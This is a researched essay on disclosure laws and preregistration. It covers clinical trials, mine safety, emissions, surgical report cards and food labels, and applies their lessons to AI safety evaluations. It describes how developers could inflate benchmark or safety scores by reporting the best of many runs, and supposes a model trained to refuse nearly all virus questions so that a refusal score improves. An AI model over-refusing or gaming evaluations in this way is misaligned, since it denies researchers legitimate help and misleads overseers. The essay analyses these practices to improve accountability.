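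One misleading paper, on a trial of the fibromyalgia drug milnacipran, reported significant improvements in pain. The FDA's reviewers concluded that patients' overall impressions had driven the result, and that the drug had no statistically significant effect on pain considered by itself.

The first two rows of the table leave little doubt that registration and reporting became normal for this group. The evidence on how companies handled bad results is weaker. Companies hid or misrepresented 17 of 29 negative or unclear trials before the law, and 1 of 6 afterwards. With so few trials, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eleven even if nothing had changed. Zou and colleagues' own test, which also includes the positive trials, is more favourable to the law. But they too describe an association, since the journals' rule and campaigns for open data were pushing companies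 in the same direction.

The law may have led companies to publish bad results that they would previously have withheld or made look better. That would be a change in reporting, and the study did not measure whether companies also designed better trials or abandoned weak drugs earlier, which would be the medical counterpart of an AI developer delaying an unsafe model.

### Late results and missing fines

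Every sponsor in that sample was seeking FDA approval to sell a drug, and the FDA already had the trial data. Sponsors in general have behaved very differently under the same law.

The government took until 2017 to introduce detailed rules on which trials the law covers and when their results are due, normally within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) wrote software to check the whole registry. By September 2019, results were due from 4,209 trials. Sponsors had posted them on time for 1,722 (41%), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523. The share on time had stopped rising in July 2018. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few. The US government's own trials had the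 worst record, with 31% on time.

The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record that the FDA had collected anything. An FDA official told them that the agency preferred voluntary compliance to legal action.

More recent figures show more trials with results, but they measure different things. Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* cites an automated tracker, set up by DeVito and colleagues' group, that found 15,095 of 19,429 trials (77.7%) had complied by October 2023. That probably includes late reports, because the tracker's headline figure counts trials that reported at any time. In a press release, the FDA (2026) said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results. The law firm King & Spalding points out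 in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the agency did not disclose which years it had examined. It is therefore unclear whether the FDA's figure represents progress since 2023.

Punctuality may have improved much less. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* (Kendall, Rechberger and colleagues, 2025) examined 255 trials of treatments for an aggressive brain cancer. Sponsors had reported only 13% of them within 12 months, with no significant difference before and after 2017. The true rate is probably lower, because the sample left out trials that had never reported. Reporting within five years rose from 74% to 95%, but this is weak evidence of improvement. Kendall and colleagues collected their data in May 2024, so any trial in the sample that finished after May 2019 must have reported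 within five years.

The FDA begins enforcement with a "pre-notice", a letter warning of a possible violation. If the sponsor does nothing, a formal notice of noncompliance may follow, and then a fine. By April 2026 the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. In July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on penalties listed no fines against the eight recipients. The agency has recently become more active. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, and in October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. It has rejected a petition to impose fines, citing its discretion, but agreed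 to the petitioners' request to make the pre-notices public, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

The letters seem to work. After 57 pre-notices about missing information, sponsors took a median of 22 days to supply it, according to research by Ramachandran and colleagues reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Some of these sponsors may have been about to report anyway, but 22 days is quick for results that were already overdue. This suggests that many sponsors who break the law give reporting a low priority until somebody writes to them, and have little wish to hide anything. A letter costs the FDA very little, so the small number of letters is harder to excuse than the lack of fines.

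The FDA's defence is that critics overestimate its powers. In *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) report that fewer than 15% of the registered studies that began between 2017 and 2023 appear to fall under the law. They also call the agency's step-by-step letters very effective and worry that too much attention to the FDA distracts universities from their own duties. The low share of studies covered is a fair reply to anyone who counts every unreported study as a violation, but it does not answer DeVito and colleagues, who had already excluded studies outside the law, or account for the FDA's own figure of 29.6%.

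Results missing from a registry may have been published elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had posted results in the registry for only 46% of them, but had published articles on 69%. Many researchers evidently consider a journal article enough, even though registry results are often more complete. Counting every form of publication, results were public within five years for 81% of the trials, while results for the other 19% came out later or not at all.

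British universities use both an American and a European trial registry, so comparing the two gives further evidence of what pressure does. Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found 1,634 trials whose results should have been posted on the American registry under the World Health Organization's guidance. The universities had posted results on time for only 26 (1.6%) and had posted nothing for 1,468 (90%). American law covered just four of the trials. On the European registry, the same universities had made strong progress since late 2018, after a parliamentary committee, journalists and a public tracker had all begun to monitor reporting there. Europe also had its own reporting rules, so publicity was not the only difference, and some trials may have appeared on both registries. Still, the universities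 evidently knew how to post results, since they were doing so on the registry that was being monitored.

### Switched outcomes

A sponsor can register a trial and publish its results on time and still mislead readers. It can name one primary outcome in the registry, find no effect on it, and present a more favorable measure in the paper. Researchers call this outcome switching. The registry entry makes the switch detectable, but only to someone who compares it with the paper.

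The COMPare project at Oxford compared reported outcomes with those named in advance for every trial that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks, beginning in October 2015. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, *COMPare*, 2019). On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes named in advance and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without saying that they were new. There can be good reasons to change an outcome, and the standards these journals endorsed allow it if the authors declare the change. The team objected to undeclared changes.

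The journals' response was arguably worse than the discrepancies. They published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none of the 31 letters they received, although both belonged to the committee that had made registration compulsory. Some editors' replies showed that they misunderstood the rules they had endorsed, and apparently few of these editors expected anyone to check the registry entries they required from every author.

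Numbers can also differ between the registry and the paper. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared the two for late-stage trials published in high-impact journals in 2016 and early 2017, and found at least one discrepancy in the results of 74% of them. This shows that neither journals nor the registry routinely compared the two versions, but because the count treats all discrepancies alike, it does not show how many of the papers were misleading.

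Many journals did not enforce registration. *Registration of published randomized trials* (Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois, 2018) pooled 40 studies covering 8,773 trials published in medical journals. About 53% of the trials were in a registry. Among trials in the studies that also checked dates, only 20% were registered in advance. A trial registered late still gets a registration number to print in the paper, but the researchers can write the entry after seeing the results, so it doesn't commit them to anything. The journals' rule still seems to have had some effect, as the share of trials in a registry rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. However, the 2007 law and other countries' policies came into force in the same period, so the journals' rule can't explain the whole increase.

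### Registered reports and detailed plans

Psychologists have also tried registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in each paper was confirmed in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

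No field predicts well enough for 96% of its hypotheses to be right, particularly with the small samples common in psychology. But the difference of 52 percentage points reflects which studies used each format as well as the effect of the format itself. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, sometimes because people doubted the original finding. Researchers with a risky idea may also choose the format because it guarantees publication, and careful researchers may prefer it anyway. Randomly assigning studies to one format or the other would settle how much each of these matters. Selection would have to be extreme, though, to account for the whole gap.

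Evidence from economics suggests that preregistration helps when it includes a pre-analysis plan, which fixes the measures, the statistical model and the treatment of awkward data in advance. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 16,000 test statistics from randomised experiments in leading economics journals. Selective reporting, whether by researchers or journals, leaves too many published results just past the threshold for significance. This excess was about as large in experiments with a registry entry as in those without one, but it was smaller in experiments that also had a pre-analysis plan.

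This is probably because an economist can register an experiment with a title, a few dates and a loose description of the outcomes, which leaves almost every later choice open. A detailed plan settles most of those choices in advance. The study can't rule out that honest researchers are more likely to write detailed plans, in which case the plans wouldn't be what makes the research more honest. But honest researchers may also be more likely to register, since registration is partly voluntary in economics, and registration alone showed no comparable benefit.

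### What AI developers face

Medical sponsors best followed registration and reporting rules when a gatekeeper controlled something they wanted. Companies seeking FDA approval for a drug registered and reported every trial, while sponsors who risked only a theoretical fine were often late. Frontier AI developers are mostly in the second group's position. No agency reviews their safety tests and approves each model before launch, as the FDA does with medicines, and a conference can reject a developer's paper but can't block its product. A regulator without the power to approve models could still use the cheapest measure that worked in medicine, which was to send a letter identifying the missing result and the date it was due.

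AI developers publish plans in their safety frameworks, but a framework covers a company's models in general and is more like the brief registry entries in economics than the detailed analysis plans. To prevent the equivalent of outcome switching, a developer would have to preregister each important test separately, specifying details such as the number of attempts the model gets, so that an outsider could check the system card against the plan. There are already people who could do this, since independent researchers examine what developers publish and some third-party assessors see more. The small team behind COMPare needed nobody's permission because the registry entries and the papers were both public.

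The problem is harder in AI because a developer can run many safety tests in an afternoon on its own computers. It could try ten versions of a test privately and preregister the one it knows its model will pass. A large drug trial takes years, involves hundreds of patients and leaves records in hospitals and at the FDA, so a company can't easily run it in secret, look at the result and then register it as if it were new. Zou and colleagues could identify ten unpublished trials because the FDA held an independent list of what the companies had done. Nobody holds such a list for AI tests. Without one, or an audit trail that records every run, a registry would contain only the tests that developers chose to enter.

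## Other industries: what disclosure laws did to firms' conduct

The clinical-trial studies mostly measured whether sponsors reported their results. Studies of disclosure laws in other industries have often been able to measure conduct too, by counting injuries, spills or tonnes of carbon dioxide before and after a law. Most compare firms under the law with similar firms outside it. If injuries fall by 20% in the first group and 8% in the second, researchers attribute the difference, 12 percentage points, to the law. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the law, and most disputes about these studies concern that assumption.

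### Mine safety: old facts in a new place

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial reform. It required mine owners that were registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to list their safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. They also had to announce within four business days any "imminent danger order", which inspectors issue for especially serious hazards. Almost all of this information was already public, because since 2000 the Mine Safety and Health Administration had published each mine's inspections, violations and injuries on its website, typically within a day of an inspection.

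Most disclosure laws release new information and draw attention to it at the same time, so either could explain a change in conduct. Here the information was already public. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, a draft of a study published in 2017, used this to isolate the effect of attention:

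1. They divided US mines into 2,726 whose owners had to make the new filings and 23,533 whose owners did not. Both groups had the same safety rules and appeared on the same website.
2. They compared each mine with itself between 2002 and 2013, so that permanent differences, such as the greater danger of coal mining, cancelled out.
3. They subtracted the change in the second group from the change in the first.
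4. They checked that the groups had moved together before 2010, including after a 2006 safety law that also followed a disaster but applied to every mine.

Relative to the other mines, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, or about one fewer injury a year for every 500 full-time workers. The injury count covers only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week. But coal mines under the rule also produced 7.1% less coal per hour of work. The extra labour cost was 0.9% of revenue, a figure that the draft's abstract and a summary by the university's business school, Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, both describe as the loss of productivity.

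Leniency by inspectors toward companies that now had more to lose from a citation probably doesn't explain the improvement. Minor citations, which companies did not have to report, also fell, and leniency cannot prevent injuries. Listed companies also did not start selling more of their most dangerous mines to private ones. The main remaining weakness is that public anger over the disaster may have put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones. The two groups responded similarly to the 2006 law, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

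Investors were probably part of the reason. Before the law, share prices did not react measurably to an imminent danger order. After it, they fell by an average of 0.7% within five trading days of an order. According to Chicago Booth, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when an order appeared in an SEC filing as when it appeared only on the safety agency's website. Few people visited that website, and it often listed a mine under the name of a subsidiary, so the filings added one useful fact by identifying the parent company responsible. Senior managers also had to certify the reports, which gave them a reason to look at their company's safety record every quarter.

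### Fracking and greenhouse gases

From about 2010, many US states required companies that extract oil and gas by fracturing rock (fracking) to disclose the location, operator and chemicals of each new well. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (*Internalizing Externalities*, 2025) studied how these rules affected rivers and streams in 16 states from 2006 to 2019. They compared watersheds (areas that drain to a common outlet) with fracking to nearby ones without it. They used monitoring-station readings of four salts that are abundant in fracking wastewater, so the result does not depend on what the companies reported.

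Concentrations of the salts fell by 9–14%, although the fall in bromide was generally not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper, *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (2023), reported 9–17%. The salts usually spike three to six months after drilling starts, when a new well produces the most wastewater. That spike shrank by 22%, and operators had fewer spills. The study's main weakness is that the states chose when to legislate and sometimes changed other rules too. Bonetti and colleagues accounted for the other rules and found no comparable fall in watersheds that had only conventional wells.

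The pressure on these companies was largely local. After disclosure began, newspapers ran more stories about fracking, more people volunteered for campaign groups, and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in counties that had a local newspaper or environmental group. This happened even though several operators might work in the same watershed, so people could not tell from a salty river which one was responsible.

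Studies of greenhouse-gas reporting found reductions of a similar size. American industrial facilities began reporting emissions to the government in 2010 and 2011, but the figures were not public until 2012, according to CoxToday, a business-school magazine. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, used this delay to separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them. Emissions fell by 7.9% after publication, while measurement alone seems to have had no effect. Companies apparently compared their facilities with those of other companies and worried about future legislation. Yang, Muller and Liang, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that power plants covered by the same reporting programme cut their emission rates by 7%.

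In 2013, Britain began requiring listed companies to disclose their emissions. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) estimated that the law cut these companies' emissions by about 8% relative to other European firms, with no significant change in gross margins. They had estimated 14–18% in a 2020 draft, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, another study of the British law, also found a reduction and attributed it to a mix of investors, competitors and other interested parties.

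Comparisons between countries are less convincing than comparisons between American mines, because energy prices and climate policies can diverge for reasons unrelated to disclosure. Governments can also stop requiring firms to report. In September 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed ending its greenhouse gas reporting programme, as Segal (2025) reported in *U.S. EPA to Scrap Requirements to Report Greenhouse Gas Emissions*.

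### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added each surgeon's. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that a hospital wouldn't look bad just because it took difficult cases.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared the two states with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. The study followed about 1.8 million elderly heart-attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. This mattered because surgeons can decline to operate on a patient but have no influence over who has a heart attack.

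Relative to other states, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4–5% less ill, judged by the time and money hospitals had spent on them in the previous year. Heart-attack patients in general did not become healthier. Surgeons performed more operations, but only on the healthier patients, who benefited slightly. Among sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by more than two percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about half a point from 5.5%. Their death rate rose in one version of the analysis but not in the other. In an earlier survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

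The adjustment for illness failed to prevent this partly because surgeons can see things about patients that the state's data leave out. For example, if 1,000 patients look identical in the data, surgeons might still be able to tell that 800 are strong, with a 2% risk of dying in surgery, and that 200 are frail, with a 10% risk of dying with surgery and a 20% risk without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 36 patients die and the published death rate is 3.6%. If they turn away the frail patients, the published rate drops to 2%, but 56 patients die.

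Even a fair adjustment for patients' risk might not have stopped surgeons from avoiding risky patients. A few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's ranking, so cautious surgeons have a reason to turn such patients away. Weak surgeons have a further reason to prefer easy cases, because their results on those cases are almost as good as strong surgeons' results.

Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements, but they counted only patients who had surgery. Dranove and colleagues did find one benefit, that more of the sickest heart-attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better. Their study covers only elderly patients over a few years, and hospitals may have improved later. The study also assumes that nothing else changed the treatment of heart disease in those two states, though the harm to sicker patients remained when the researchers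 compared them with only three nearby states.

An AI developer could game a published score in a similar way. If a law required it to publish the share of dangerous biology questions its model refuses, it could train the model to refuse nearly all questions about viruses. The score would improve, but vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool.

### Restaurant grades and the salmonella outbreak

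In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades of A, B or C for restaurants to display to customers. Five years later the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Their finding became the standard example of successful disclosure. Fung, Graham and Weil relied on it in *Full Disclosure*, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the study.

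In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reproduced the result and then obtained hospital data going back to 1983. The data showed that a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California had peaked in about 1994, so illness was already falling across the region before any restaurant posted a grade. When they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading policies, they found almost the same "effect". The effect in Los Angeles disappeared when they used those counties for comparison and corrected the statistical model.

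In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. Admissions in Los Angeles had fallen markedly relative to central and northern California, though not relative to the rest of Southern California. This was perhaps because the grades had also influenced restaurants in neighbouring counties. A response to the reply, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, showed that adding two earlier years of data removes the effect. I think the critics have the better case, because influence on neighbours cannot explain a decline that began years before the grades.

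That leaves the value of grades open. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's other findings, that inspection scores rose and diners paid more attention to hygiene. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reported a later study with a more favorable result for the grades New York introduced in 2010. As with the mines, it also mattered where people saw the information. In San Francisco, *Digitizing Disclosure* found that showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. Restaurants that received a prominent "hygiene alert" on Yelp were less likely to receive a second one.

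Inspectors, as well as restaurants, can distort grades. Christensen and colleagues cite Jin and Leslie's finding that inspectors became more likely to award scores just above a grade boundary once they knew customers would see the grade. The Transparency Policy Project cites Daniel Ho's research on grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. His article *Fudging the Nudge* drew on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions.

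### Nutrition labels as a model for AI

People who want AI developers to describe their training data often ask for "nutrition facts", a short standard summary like the one on a packet of food. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that the results of food labelling give the idea little support. In 1994 the FDA tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, both later abandoned random checks. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

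Private lawsuits have filled little of the gap. Federal law lets competitors, but not shoppers, sue over a false label. The juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over the labelling of a pomegranate drink, but a jury found for Coca-Cola in 2016. AI companies might police one another in the same way, since they have the expertise, but a company that uses questionable data itself has little reason to sue a rival for doing the same.

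Labels can also be accurate but unhelpful. After companies had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were unlikely to be penalized for over-reporting. An AI developer could likewise state that its training data may contain personal information and copyrighted work, which would probably be true but help nobody.

Disclosures are harder to check for AI than for food. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice without the manufacturer's cooperation. No known test of a finished model can identify all of its training data, so an inspector would need the developer's records. Shen and colleagues treat this as part of an "enforcement gap", one of three gaps they identify in rules on AI data disclosure.

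### What the successes had in common

| Disclosure | Could people measure the harm? | Was the measure standard? | Who could punish the firm? | Who checked? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety filings | Yes, as injuries | Yes | Investors and regulators | Federal inspectors | 13% fewer injuries |
| Fracking wells | Yes, but not always by operator | Yes, for salts in water | Local residents, press and officials | Monitoring stations, for the water | Salts down 9–14% |
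| Greenhouse gases | Yes, in tonnes | Yes | Investors, rivals and legislators | Regulators received the US reports | Emissions down 7–8% |
| Heart-surgery report cards | Yes, as deaths | Yes, with imperfect adjustment | Patients and insurers | State agencies | Worse care for sicker patients |
| Restaurant grades | Poorly, because outbreaks swamp the figures | Only loosely | Diners | Inspectors, inconsistently | Disputed |
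| Nutrition labels | Contents, yes | Yes | Shoppers and competitors | Almost nobody after random checks ended | Many false figures |

The heart-surgery report cards met all four conditions about as well as the mine filings did, but they still did harm because surgeons could choose their patients. A mine owner could improve its injury figures by making its mines safer or closing the worst ones, and either would protect miners. Disclosure works best when a firm cannot improve its figures without also reducing the harm.

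AI developers are more like the surgeons. A developer usually chooses which dangers to test for, how hard to push the model and which version to test. It could lower its reported risk by skipping a test the model might fail, just as a surgeon could by turning away a frail patient.

AI disclosures are also poorly standardized. The facilities in Tomar's study could compare themselves with their peers because they all counted tonnes of the same gases. Two developers that each report a "low" risk of helping someone make a biological weapon may have used different questions, judges and thresholds, so neither can tell from the other's report whether it is behind. Independent checking is also weak. Federal inspectors visit every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times, whereas AI developers run many of their own safety tests.

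The prospects for punishment are better. Some frontier developers belong to listed companies, so a legislature could copy the mine-safety rule and require those companies to disclose failed safety tests and waived safeguards in financial reports certified by senior managers. System cards already contain some of this information, but probably few investors read them. Mine investors had reason to care about safety because a violation could lead to a fine or a closure. A failed safety test would worry AI investors much less if no authority could delay the product. Tomar's finding about future legislation may apply to AI more easily, since developers also have reason to fear stricter rules.

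The analogy is weakest for catastrophes, because they are too rare to count. Leaks of customer data or cases of dangerous medical advice could be counted, much like mining injuries, and a disclosure law might reduce them by a similar amount. But suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a disclosure law cuts that to 0.5%, a far larger effect than any in the studies above. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 90% to about 95%, so researchers could learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the law had worked. They would have to count something more frequent, such as near-misses or failed safeguards. Mining's equivalent is safety citations, but those depend on a common rulebook and on inspectors who do not work for the mine.

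## AI research and evaluations: preregistration and selective reporting

An AI developer can run a test, say, 27 times and report only the best result, which misleads readers even if every published number is accurate. A mine owner reporting annual injuries can't do this because they can't rerun the year.

Suppose a company has 27 equally good variants of a model, and each would score 1,200 on a perfectly accurate test. The real test has a standard error of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the scores fall within 10 points of 1,200. The highest of 27 such scores is on average two standard errors above the true score, so if the company publishes only the highest, it can expect to report about 1,220. There is a 99% chance that at least one variant will score 1,210 or more. If the company tested the winner again, the new score would on average be 1,200.

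Selective reporting can inflate safety scores in the same way. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 6% of prompts of a certain kind, and the company runs 27 tests, each with 250 new prompts of that kind. The lowest rate of harmful answers in any one test will probably be about 3%.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a 20-point lead means that visitors prefer the leading model about 53 times in 100. This small difference in quality can move a model several places up a ranking that journalists and companies follow closely.

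The researchers combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private variants, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025. Google had ten private variants in that period. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, and no academic laboratory had any. The site published scores only for models released to the public, so a company could test many variants and release the one that did best.

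Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores, so they do not know how much Meta gained. They estimated the possible gain in two ways, one of which was a simulation. The paper gives two inconsistent figures for the simulation, about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20. The first figure would require the variants' scores to be more than twice as spread out as the second would.

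The other was a live experiment. The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between the two entries. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose, and that the two scores for the identical models were within each other's margin of error. It estimated that a company testing 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new visitors voted. It also said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any provider test privately, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in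 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena also has an interest, since its business depends on people trusting the rankings.

LMArena is right about the simulation, and its figure of 11 points is more believable than 100. But its point about the margin of error does not answer the criticism. A 17-point gap between identical models is mostly noise, and a company that publishes only its best score is selecting for that noise. New votes correct the error slowly. If a variant is chosen because its first 3,000 votes were unusually favorable and then receives 3,000 ordinary ones, half of the inflation remains, and most of the publicity about a new model comes in its first days. LMArena also argues that private testing helps companies find their best model. This is true when the variants differ in quality, as the two larger ones probably did, and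 users benefit if the company releases the version that won. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed the company would release that version.

Readers could learn from the published policy that private testing was allowed, but not how many variants a company had tested to get a particular score. A reader who knows that a score is the best of 27 can discount it. The researchers recommended that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit each provider to, for example, three private variants at a time. In the example above, the best of three would be inflated by about 8 points instead of 20. LMArena did not agree to publish the scores of unreleased models. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

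### Workshops and checklists

Machine-learning researchers have tried preregistration on a small scale. NeurIPS hosted workshops for preregistered studies in 2020 and 2021, but they drew few submissions compared with the main conference. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams report that AI research venues still do not require preregistration.

Reproducibility checklists have spread much further. NeurIPS introduced one in 2019 that asks authors whether they have supplied their code, data and experimental settings. The growing number of NeurIPS papers that mention GitHub suggests that more authors now share code, but it is weak evidence that the checklist is responsible. The count starts in 2019, so it can't be compared with earlier years. The most notable change came in 2021, when the conference opened a datasets and benchmarks track, whose authors would probably publish a repository anyway. Many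 papers still mention no code.

Shared code also does little about selective reporting. Anyone can rerun the published experiment and get the published result, but the code does not show how many other versions the researchers tried first. Vaccaro (2026) makes this point in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, in reply to colleagues who think open code is a sufficient safeguard for AI research. A sceptic could run other versions, but reviewers have little time and each run costs money.

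### A template for experiments on AI agents

Vaccaro discusses studies in which language models replace human volunteers, for example in economic games or moral dilemmas. Researchers run these studies to learn about people or, increasingly, about the models, since companies now use AI agents to negotiate and make purchases. Researchers have many choices to make in these experiments, including which model to use, how to word the prompt, and what to do when the model refuses to answer.

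To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models exhibit anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The experiment combined nine models, three background instructions, three distances between the irrelevant number and the truth, three ways of presenting that number, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 defensible versions. On an index where people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the irrelevant number, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models that agreed, report "consistent evidence" of anchoring, and appear to have checked the finding thoroughly.

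Vaccaro's template has researchers commit themselves on each of these choices before they collect data:

| What researchers record in advance | What this is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings, and limits on time, length and retries | Switching to whatever gives the desired result |
| The full text of every prompt | Rewording the question until an effect appears |
| Pilot history: how many prompts and models they tried, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis | Presenting the winner of a long search as a first attempt |
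| Which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory | Presenting a surprise as a prediction |
| Main outcome, statistical test and decision rule | Choosing the most flattering measure |
| The version and instructions of any model that grades the answers | Changing the grader |
| Treatment of refusals and malformed answers | Dropping inconvenient answers |
| Every model and prompt in a robustness check, with a promise to report them all | Testing six models and reporting the three that "worked" |
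| Rules for changing the design after a first stage | Inventing a reason for the change afterwards |
| Plans for sharing data and code, and a statement that data collection has not begun | Registering a finished study |

The last entry is the weakest because it depends on the researcher's word, since a laboratory can hide when it first questioned a model. The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, and compares AI experiments with reviews of published studies, which researchers can also redo endlessly and now commonly register. This rebuts the claim that preregistration is pointless, but it doesn't make a false date easier to detect. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, and relies on the pilot history and shared records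 to make lying riskier.

The date on a preregistered plan is useful only if it shows that the researchers wrote the plan before they saw the data. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academics test AI models, has a registered plan and a list of departures from it, which is more than most papers offer. It describes the plan as time-stamped before the manuscript went online. That time stamp alone cannot show whether the researchers had already seen the data when they wrote the plan.

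### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) presents a way to ensure that registration comes before the real test. Researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run the test on the first qualifying model released. They can't have tried the method on that model before registering, because no outsider had access to it.

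They checked this with two questions whose answers they knew. In one, models had to identify which of 100 peer reviews were written by AI. The right answer was none, because the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days, and the second day should have been lower in calories about half the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted a result as a false finding if it was at least three percentage points too high. When a combination produced a false finding on one model, they tried it on the next model to be released. It failed to produce one there in 17 of 23 cases on the first question and 32 of 44 on the second.

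The researchers also followed their own advice, registering the study on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released the next eligible model, Grok 4.20. From a random day in the period, the median wait for a suitable model would have been ten days. Six of the seven tricks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

These success rates do not show that new models are hard to manipulate. With 100 diaries, a model that only guessed would reach the three-point mark about 31% of the time, so about 69% of those results would disappear at the next attempt. The observed rate for the diaries was 73%. The comparison is rough because the models were not simply guessing, but it suggests that the method works much like new votes on Chatbot Arena, by replacing a selected result with a fresh one. The method is still useful, and in a further check it detected real effects about as often as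 repeating the test on the same model did.

A frontier developer can avoid this safeguard because it has its own next model long before the public does. The safeguard suits third-party evaluators better. They could register their tests before the developer gave them access to a new model, and the developer's access records would confirm the order of events.

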